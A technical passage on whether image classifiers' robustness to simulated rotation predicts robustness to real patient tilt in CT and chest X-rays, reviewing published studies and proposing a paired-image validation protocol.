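Slice thickness then matters because software has to interpolate between slices. In a scan with pixels 1 millimetre wide and slices 5 millimetres thick, a 15-degree lean moves a point 100 millimetres from the axis by 26 millimetres along the body, or about five slices. A small nodule that appears in only one slice can lose half its contrast when interpolated halfway to the next. A scanner would instead measure the tissue directly in the new orientation.

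A requirement for scans therefore needs a limit for each of three axes. Testing every combination of 31 angles on each axis would take 29,791 runs per scan. For MRI, the requirement also needs to define a zero point, because operators can angle the slices to follow the patient, so a tilted head may look straight in the images.

Tests on simulated scans alone leave these questions unanswered. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026) tested tumour-outlining software on simulated MRI scans of 60 brains. It rotated images by up to 15 degrees in training but did not include rotation among its eight test conditions, and it left real scans to future work.

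### Studies that compare simulated and real rotation

No published study appears to run a diagnostic classifier on software-turned and physically tilted X-rays of the same patients. The closest comparison uses CT. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A research on the improved rotational robustness for thoracic organ delineation*, trained networks to outline the lungs, heart and spinal cord on slices from patients who lay straight. They then tested them on two sets:

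- 3,000 slices from 171 other straight patients, which software had turned by random angles of up to 30 degrees each way
- scans of 35 patients who had really lain rotated, by 1.5 to 9.34 degrees

Training on slices rotated in software improved the results on both the simulated and real sets, as did training one network on all three organs instead of a separate network for each. This suggests that simulated rotation can identify improvements that also help with real rotation. On the simulated set, the separate networks missed an organ entirely in 669 cases, compared with 34 for the joint network.

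The study can't show whether both kinds of rotation do equal harm, because the two sets contain different patients and ranges of angles, and Zhang and colleagues scored one by slice and the other by whole scan. The result is also weak evidence about chest X-rays. When a patient twists, the image in a CT slice turns in its own plane, but the shadows in an X-ray are rearranged.

Most of the work on X-rays concerns measuring the patient's position. *Learning Patient Rotation Using Synthetic X-ray Images from 3D CT Volumes* (Fok, Fieselmann and colleagues, 2023) generated 21 simulated X-rays from each of 80 CT scans, with the patient turned from −20 to 20 degrees in 2-degree steps. A network estimated the angle to within about 2 degrees in most cases, but it was tested only on simulated images. Some evidence suggests that such training carries over to real patients. In *Synthetic Data Generated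 from CT Scans for Patient Pose Assessment* (Laufer and colleagues, 2025), first training on 3,077 simulated image pairs improved the assessment of real ankle positions by up to 11 percentage points.

Tilting an X-ray beam changes which structures overlap in the image, so rotating the finished image cannot imitate it. Such a tilt can affect a diagnosis. *Bone support correlation of X-Ray and CT for a new PE-glenoid* compared human readings of X-rays of artificial shoulder joints with CT scans, which showed whether there was a gap beneath the implant. Under the more inclusive of two ways of counting, sensitivity was 81.3% with the beam straight, 75.0% with a 10-degree tilt in one direction and 62.5% at 20 degrees. It stayed at 81.3% for both tilts in the opposite direction. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 16 gaps, in which case the fall to 62.5% is three more misses.

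### Does robustness to synthetic changes carry over?

Research on everyday photographs gives reasons for caution. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered existing photographs, for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Others used new, unaltered photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating the process used for a standard test set.

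More accurate classifiers usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues subtracted this advantage. If acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one, its effective robustness is:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary classifiers with a standard-test accuracy of acc₁ achieve on the new test. If classifiers that score 80% on the standard test typically score 70% on the new one, a classifier that scores 80% on the standard test and 73% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

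Effective robustness to synthetic changes barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for changes such as noise and blur and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. These figures combine many changes, and Taori and colleagues did not rule out that a particular synthetic change could predict a particular natural one.

In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 synthetic changes into six groups, one of them for spatial transformations. Across 21 classifiers, the average correlation between robustness to two changes was 0.67 when they came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups. A rotation sweep may therefore indicate how a classifier handles other spatial changes, but is unlikely to show how the classifier handles poor exposure.

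Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared simulated and real bad weather for software that labels each part of a street scene. Average performance on 15 synthetic changes had a correlation of 0.759 with performance in real conditions, but the correlation varied widely across individual changes.

| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
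|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, and simulated snow was a good predictor even though it looked different from real snow. A clinician's opinion that artificially rotated X-rays look realistic therefore does not show that they predict performance on real tilts, though it is useful for checking labels.

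Results from simulated in-plane rotation should carry over to real images better than results from simulated fog, because software can reproduce the geometry of rotation exactly, but nobody has shown this for chest X-rays. Even a high correlation between simulated and real results would not be enough for a safety requirement. If every classifier lost 2 points of sensitivity on simulated rotations and 10 on real ones, the sweep would rank the classifiers correctly but greatly underestimate the number of missed cancers.

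### Why derived sets are still worth making

Real tilted X-rays that show cancer are scarce. If 1 X-ray in 200 shows lung cancer, 1 in 50 is tilted by more than 10 degrees, and the two are unrelated, a hospital would need about 4 million X-rays to find 400 tilted ones that show cancer. Each would also need its own diagnosis, whereas a rotated copy of an existing X-ray keeps the original's diagnosis.

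A sweep varies only the angle, so a large drop in sensitivity points to tilt once control images have ruled out filler and blur. The team can then reject the classifier within minutes, before looking for any tilted patients. A pass is weaker evidence, because real tilts bring difficulties that the sweep leaves out.

### Joining a sweep to a smaller set of real tilts

The team can check the sweep against pairs of real X-rays, one upright and one tilted, of the same patient. *CheXphoto* (2020) has a similar structure for a different problem, X-rays that someone has photographed. Its test set contains both real photographs and software imitations of the same 668 X-rays. For tilt, a team could proceed as follows:

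1. Search the archive for patients with confirmed lung cancer who had two frontal X-rays within a week, preferably on the same type of machine. Repeat X-rays at the bedside are a likely source.
2. Measure the slant of the spine in both, and keep pairs in which one is nearly upright and the other leans by, say, 8 to 15 degrees.
3. Grade patient rotation separately, and record wires, missing anatomy and the type of machine.
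4. Turn the upright X-ray by software until its spine has the same slant as in the tilted one.
5. Run the classifier on the upright, software-turned and really tilted images.

The table applies to pairs in which the classifier finds the cancer in the upright image.

| Software-turned image | Really tilted image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | The classifier tolerates this tilt in this patient |
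| Found | Missed | Something that came with the real tilt, such as patient rotation or missing lung |
| Missed | Found | Filler, blur, or a slanting border or marker |
| Missed | Missed | Probably the tilt itself |

If the classifier misses the cancer only in the image that was tilted when it was taken, the team can rotate that image upright in software and run the classifier again. If it still misses the cancer, the tilt is probably not the cause. The team can then check whether such misses are concentrated among patients who were twisted during the X-ray or imaged with portable machines.

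Suppose the team finds 100 pairs, and the classifier detects 93 cancers in the software-turned images but only 85 in the actually tilted ones. If 10 cancers were found only in the turned images and 2 only in the tilted ones, the gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 15. The sweep would be too optimistic for this hospital, though by an uncertain amount. Even if both totals were the same, with four cancers found only in the turned images and four only in the tilted ones, the true gap could be more than 5 points in either direction.

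A chest phantom can help explain a gap between the classifier's results on simulated and real rotation. The team could place artificial nodules in the phantom, X-ray it upright and at several tilts, and digitally rotate the upright images to match. The phantom has no wires or illness and does not twist, so the remaining differences come from the images themselves. If the classifier gives similar results on both kinds of phantom image but not on both kinds of patient image, the gap is more likely to come from the patients' condition or position than from the software rotation.
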